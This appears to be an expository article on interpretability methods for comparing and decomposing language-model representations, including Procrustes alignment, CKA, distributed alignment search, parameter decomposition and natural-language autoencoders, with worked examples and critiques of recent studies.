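Suppose two networks process the same inputs. Let X be a table of one network's activation vectors, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the other network. Subtract each column's average from its entries. *Orthogonal Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of the difference. A formula gives the answer directly. Factor XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The best rotation is Q = UVᵀ, and the remaining error is

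‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of Σ).

If either network's layer rotates, Q changes to match and the remaining error stays the same. The error measures how much the networks differ beyond a rotation, and Q maps a direction in one network to the other. Stretching one axis changes the error, because no rotation can undo a stretch.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) doesn't match coordinates at all. Within each network, it takes the dot product of every pair of activation vectors. This gives two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which show how similar each network makes each pair of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between these tables, and lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. The linear version, as given by Kornblith,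 Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

A rotation does not change the score, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying a whole layer by one number does not change it either, but rescaling a single axis does. In the two-feature example, the original vectors and their rotated copies have a CKA of 1. Tripling the coordinate for A lowers it to 0.78.

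The next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, but a similarity measure that ignores all such maps can fail to distinguish representations. Kornblith and colleagues prove that this happens when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. For example, an invertible matrix can turn any three linearly independent vectors in three dimensions into any other linearly independent three, so the measure would give all such representations the same score. It would also weight directions with tiny variance as much as directions with large variance, although networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions with large variance.

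One argument for ignoring rotations is based on training. With plain gradient descent and initial weights that favour no direction, training is equally likely to produce a layer and any rotated version of it. The argument is weaker for most language models because they are trained with Adam, which breaks this symmetry.

| Measure | After rotating one layer | After rescaling the whole layer | After mixing |
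|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes error, with both tables first scaled to the same size | Same | Same | Can change |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change |
| Canonical correlation analysis, which pairs the most correlated directions | Same | Same | Same |
| Correlation between matched single coordinates | Can change | Same | Can change |

CKA matched corresponding layers in networks with different random initializations or different widths, where earlier measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues also used it to show that early layers learn similar representations on different datasets, while later layers do not.

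### What a similarity score can hide

Two networks can have a high CKA and still differ greatly in the features they represent. Suppose one network represents features a and b as (3a, b), and another represents a and c as (3a, c). If the three features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, although the networks share only one of their two features. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the same problem for comparisons of brains and models, which can look very similar while sharing only some features.

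The scores also can't measure whether axes agree, because rotating either network leaves them unchanged. Khosla and others found that networks and brains do share axes to some extent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which cites their 2024 work, attributes the shared axes to the constraints of a task. According to de Varda and colleagues, this account applies to single units only where a function acts on each entry separately, so it doesn't predict special axes in the residual stream.

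Their own tests nevertheless showed a small advantage for the original axes there. De Varda and colleagues also fitted a linear readout for each linguistic feature. In every model, a few coordinates carried more of the readout's weight in the original basis than after random rotations. Neither CKA nor the Procrustes error could have detected these effects.

### One rotation between separately trained transformers

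In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether separately trained transformers differ mainly by a rotation of the residual stream. One test used Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained from nine different random seeds. Another used a two-layer toy model that tracks nested brackets.

McCann trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia and applied it to the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were on average worse than predicting the mean activation. McCann then used a single batch of text to fit one Procrustes rotation for each pair of copies at each point in the network. After the rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

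This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the copies have the same features. In the toy model, SAEs also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore mean only that the rotation lined up the directions of high variance.

A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. For Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two copies rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation accounts for a substantial part of the difference between copies, but many features still don't match.

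McCann further argues that the rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. For a d-dimensional rotation Q,

‖Q − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of Q).

That sum is close to 0 for a random rotation, so with d = 512 the distance ‖Q − I‖ should be about 32. The measured average was 31.99. Matching the axes in a different order brought Q only about 7% closer, which McCann attributes to chance. De Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the original axes, which is compatible with this result because such a weak preference would probably barely change a distance calculated from the whole matrix.

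Another of McCann's results is harder to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, nearly all the decoder directions in one copy's SAE closely matched a direction in another's at the intermediate layers, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the two residual streams differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, with many of their directions barely moving during training, in which case we could learn little about either language model from the matches.

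McCann also states in the abstract that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the experiments applied those vectors without rotating them. On Pythia, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed the output of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as that of the copy they came from. The experiments did not test whether rotating the vectors would restore their intended effect.

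Similar activations don't guarantee similar mechanisms either. In the toy model, McCann aligned the weights of different copies as closely as possible and compared the effects of removing each of ten components. The effects in one copy correlated with those in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. Both models are also small, so it isn't clear how well one rotation would work for models with billions of parameters.

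### Finding the subspace that carries one variable

To study how a single network works, a researcher can start with a hypothesis about a variable it computes. In 2023, Atticus Geiger and others introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a subspace that behaves like the hypothesised variable.

One of their tasks shows a network four symbols. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs of symbols match or if neither pair does. A researcher might suppose that the network first works out whether the left pair matches. DAS tests this as follows:

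1. Choose a layer, a number of dimensions k and a starting rotation.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record both activation vectors.
3. Rotate both vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network on the result, and compare its answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, so that the answers agree more often. Then test the final rotation on new pairs of inputs.

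Suppose only the left pair matches in the base input, and the left pair doesn't match in the source input. The network normally answers "no" to the base input. If the swap transfers only whether the left pair matches, the network should treat neither pair as matching and answer "yes".

The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. It should be compared with the score of a subspace that has no effect. That baseline is 50% if the left pair matches in half of all inputs, because half of the swaps then shouldn't change the answer. In Geiger and others' small network, learned subspaces scored close to 100%, while searches limited to groups of single neurons missed the structure.

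If q₁, …, qₖ are the learned directions and P = q₁q₁ᵀ + … + qₖqₖᵀ, the swap produces

h_base + P(h_source − h_base).

Rotating the learned directions within their subspace leaves P unchanged, so DAS can find a subspace but not meaningful axes within it. DAS also still works if the whole layer is rotated, because the learned directions can rotate with it. But P uses the same directions for reading and writing, as directional ablation does, so the method assumes that the ordinary dot product separates the variable from everything else.

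### Subspaces that pass for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and others described this problem in 2023. In a simple example, a layer turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), and the rest of the network computes

2 × (second coordinate) + (third coordinate).

The output is x, and only the third coordinate produces it. The first coordinate varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

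A base input of 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 has activations (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as predicted. Swapping the first or second coordinate alone doesn't change the output. The swap along (1, 1, 0) transfers the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate to the second, where it affects the output.

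The third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), also scores perfectly, and so does (1, 0, 1), which swaps the whole activation. A perfect score therefore doesn't identify a unique direction. Makelov and others found such misleading subspaces in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name.

A researcher can check for this problem by splitting a learned direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that affects them. If the swap works only with both parts together, it may be using a dormant route. Zhengxuan Wu and others objected in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also fail this kind of test, and that the failures Makelov and others saw came from how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. The test is hard to interpret for distributed features, because their parts may have an effect only in combination. Even so, a swap is weaker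 evidence about how the network normally works if it creates activations that no ordinary input produces.

### When the map is too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, but a network might store a variable nonlinearly. Replacing the rotation with a flexible invertible function would let the search find such variables, but it would also make the test much easier to pass.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and others proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. If different inputs produce different activation vectors, the map can identify the input from its vector and compute whatever variable the hypothesis names. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation vector for which the rest of the network gives the predicted answer. The map has then done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

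Their experiments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the same name-completion task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. The score is therefore informative only if the map is limited, for example to rotations, and there is reason to think that the limit fits how the network stores information. Running the same search on an untrained copy is a useful control, as it is for SAEs. Even a restricted map can score well by chance if it has many dimensions and few training examples.

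### Features with more than one dimension

Some features have no natural single axis. Joshua Engels and others (2024) found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as points around circles. They looked for groups of SAE features with similar directions, then examined the subspace each group spanned.

If day k lies at the angle θ = k × 360°/7, its coordinates in the plane are (cos θ, sin θ). Neither coordinate represents a day by itself, and the two aren't independent. For example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Engels and others call a feature *irreducible* if it can't be separated into independent features of lower dimension, or into features that don't occur together.

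They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing only the position on the circle changed the answers in ways that suggest the models do. De Varda and colleagues mention a related result for numbers, which models represent along a helix.

The data can determine the plane but not the axes within it. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have the same variance and the same kurtosis, 1.5, in every direction, so neither PCA nor a search for unusual kurtosis can single out particular axes. One researcher's first axis might point towards Monday and another's towards Thursday. Both would describe the same circle, and "two days later" would be a turn of about 103 degrees for both. If one researcher's axes were a mirror image of the other's, the turn would be in the opposite direction.

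An ordinary SAE may hide this structure. If its dictionary has one entry for each day, it can rebuild every point exactly using a single active entry of size 1. The resulting list of days doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. That relationship can be seen in the directions of the entries, since neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90.

*Block-sparse* methods treat groups of directions as units instead. If z₁, …, zₘ are the codes for m groups, each of which may have several entries, the penalty is

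‖z₁‖ + … + ‖zₘ‖,

the sum of their lengths. Rotating the entries within a group changes neither the lengths nor, if the directions rotate too, the reconstruction. The penalty encourages few active groups without favouring any axes inside them.

Suppose a four-dimensional layer has a weekday circle in one plane and a month circle in another. If a text mentions only a weekday, the penalty is 1 when the groups are these two planes. If each group instead mixes the two planes equally, both groups have a length of 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41, so the method selects the right planes. But if every text mentions both a weekday and a month, the penalty is 2 for the right planes and averages about 1.80 for the mixed ones. The method would then select the mixed planes, for the same reason that a search for sparse coordinates fails when A and B are present too often.

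The researcher also has to choose the size of the groups. A group that is too large can merge separate features, and one that is too small splits a single feature. Subspaces may still describe representations well where individual directions differ between SAE seeds, as with the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Parameter decomposition* looks for parts of the network's weights that do separate jobs. It avoids choosing axes for the activations and can be applied to attention layers as well as MLP blocks. Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others introduced an early version in 2025. Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq and others presented *stochastic parameter decomposition*, which is easier to train.

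This version writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ.

Component c reads the direction v_c from the layer's input and writes the direction u_c to its output. For each input, small trained functions estimate the importance g_c of each component, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the component by

g_c + (1 − g_c)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays in place. One with an importance of 0 may be kept, weakened or removed at random, so it should make no difference to the output.

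The training loss has three parts. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must give nearly the same output when its components are randomly weakened, and the total importance must be small. Training therefore favors a faithful set of components, with only a few needed for each input.

Rotating the layer's input by Q changes W to WQᵀ and v_c to Qv_c. The components still sum to the weights and the errors stay the same size, so the loss does not depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream.

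The early tests used toy networks where the right answer was known. One was the network that stores five features in two dimensions. The methods recovered the five columns of its weight matrix, one for each feature, as separate components. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the approach to small transformers in late 2025. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model and found components in GPT-2 Small that corresponded to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". These examples show that the method can find readable components in a real language model, but they don't fully explain one.

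Many different sets of components can add up to the same weights. Suppose W is the two-dimensional identity matrix, so the layer copies its input. One component can copy the horizontal part of the input and another the vertical part, or the two can copy the parts along the diagonals. Both pairs add up to W. If every input lies along the horizontal or vertical axis, each input uses only one component of the first pair but both components of the second. If every input lies along a diagonal, the reverse is true. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

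The choice of data still matters, as it does for ICA and SAEs. The researcher also decides how much the output may change, how strongly to penalise importance, and when several simple components should count as one mechanism. A component that copies "golf" information from one layer may belong to the same mechanism as later components that use it, but the sum of matrices doesn't determine which components to group together.

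### Translating activations into text

Another approach describes the whole activation vector in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models for this at Anthropic. One turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the other turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

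‖h − ĥ‖².

Rotating both vectors leaves this error unchanged, so the training goal doesn't depend on the coordinates. It also doesn't require the descriptions to make sense. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, then limited how far the describing model could drift during reinforcement learning. After training on the summaries alone, the two models explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

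Their tests suggest that the meaning of the words carries most of the information. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be surprising if the two models had developed a hidden code.

The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, they repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

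Researchers can edit a description to test its effect on the model. When Claude was planning a rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited words in the description, for example replacing "rabbit" with "mouse". They then turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The main weakness is that descriptions often include false details. For a text about Korean history, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. These checks cover only statements about the input text. Statements about what the model is "thinking" are much harder to check, and a good reconstruction doesn't show whether they are true. The model that rebuilds the vector is a copy of the target model's early layers,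 so a description that mostly restates the input could produce a similar vector without explaining how the target model uses the vector.

A simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses a linear map to read out concepts from a layer. It averages Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how small changes at that layer affect later activity. If an invertible matrix M changes the layer's coordinates from h to Mh, the Jacobian J becomes JM⁻¹, and JM⁻¹Mh = Jh, so the reading stays the same. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that uses separate Jacobians for different clusters of activations, then combines them into one map. It revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original did, although they present the result as preliminary.

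Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully decomposing networks into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team finds translation into text tractable and uses it in monitoring, but doesn't yet consider it reliable enough to be a primary defence.

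### What each method gives up

A researcher with a reliable list of named features could look up a concept, see when it was present, and remove it to test its effect. Each alternative to such a list provides only part of this.

| Method | What it provides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes alignment | A map between two networks and a measure of how well they fit | Names for directions, and evidence that the networks use them in the same way |
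| CKA | One score for how similarly two networks arrange their inputs | Any way to tell which features they share |
| Distributed alignment search | A subspace that behaves like a variable the researcher proposed | Variables that nobody thought to test |
| Block-sparse methods | Groups of directions, such as the plane of a circle | A meaning for each coordinate within a group |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights that matter on particular inputs | A direct list of what an activation vector represents, since the parts describe operations |
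| Translation into text | A readable description of one activation vector | A fixed vocabulary, exact amounts and reliable details |
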